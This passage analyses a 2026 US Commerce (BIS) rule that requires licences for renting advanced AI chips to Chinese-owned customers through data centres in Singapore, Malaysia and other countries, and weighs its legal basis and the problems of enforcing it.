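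The companies have a good argument that the old rules allowed renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS said in 2009 that supplying computing power was outside the export rules and repeated the reasoning in 2014. Wiley reads the old rules as allowing data centres to serve customers who could not have bought the chips. BIS also told operators in May 2026 that they need not stop using their chips. The House would have had little reason to pass a bill to control renting to Chinese companies if it was already illegal.

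BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Those controls already required a licence to export chips *for* a company with a Chinese parent, as well as *to* one. A cloud company that rents spare machines to a Chinese customer for a week has hardly imported them for that customer. The case is less clear when a company buys servers for a single Chinese tenant that pays roughly the full price in advance, because one could reasonably say that those chips went abroad for the tenant. The 2009 letter does not settle that case, because the company that requested it wrote about shared machines, not a data centre with one customer. A court would probably have to look at each contract.

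### Can BIS enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and questions whether BIS could have achieved as much by enforcing its existing controls. The second criticism is fair for the new shipping licences, because sending restricted chips on to China was already illegal, but it is much weaker for the remote-access licence. INF Tech used its chips in Jakarta without anybody moving them to China, so better enforcement of the old rules would probably not have stopped it.

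Supporters in Congress see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The harder problem is that BIS depends on foreign companies to report on their own customers. A data centre operator in Malaysia has to notice that its tenant is Chinese, count the chips, and ask BIS for permission to keep serving that tenant, even if it is the operator's best customer. BIS can check the first sale, because a chipmaker or server maker usually has records in the United States. It is much less likely to notice a later change of tenant, which leaves no record at a port or customs office.

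It could ask the host country for help, but Singapore, for example, does not enforce other countries' export controls. After the rule came out, two Singapore ministries said they "do not condone" companies using ties to the country to get around other countries' laws, and were asking affected companies about the effect on their business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The rule threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export system for countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats might persuade a government to act, but they would penalise a whole economy for the conduct of a few data centres.

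BIS has more direct power over the owners of the chips. It can put a company on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed and Apex four days after the rule took effect, and most data centre operators will want to buy another generation of American chips. Large operators with many customers therefore have a strong reason to check who those customers are. The companies the rule most needs to reach, which exist to serve one Chinese tenant, have less reason to do so.
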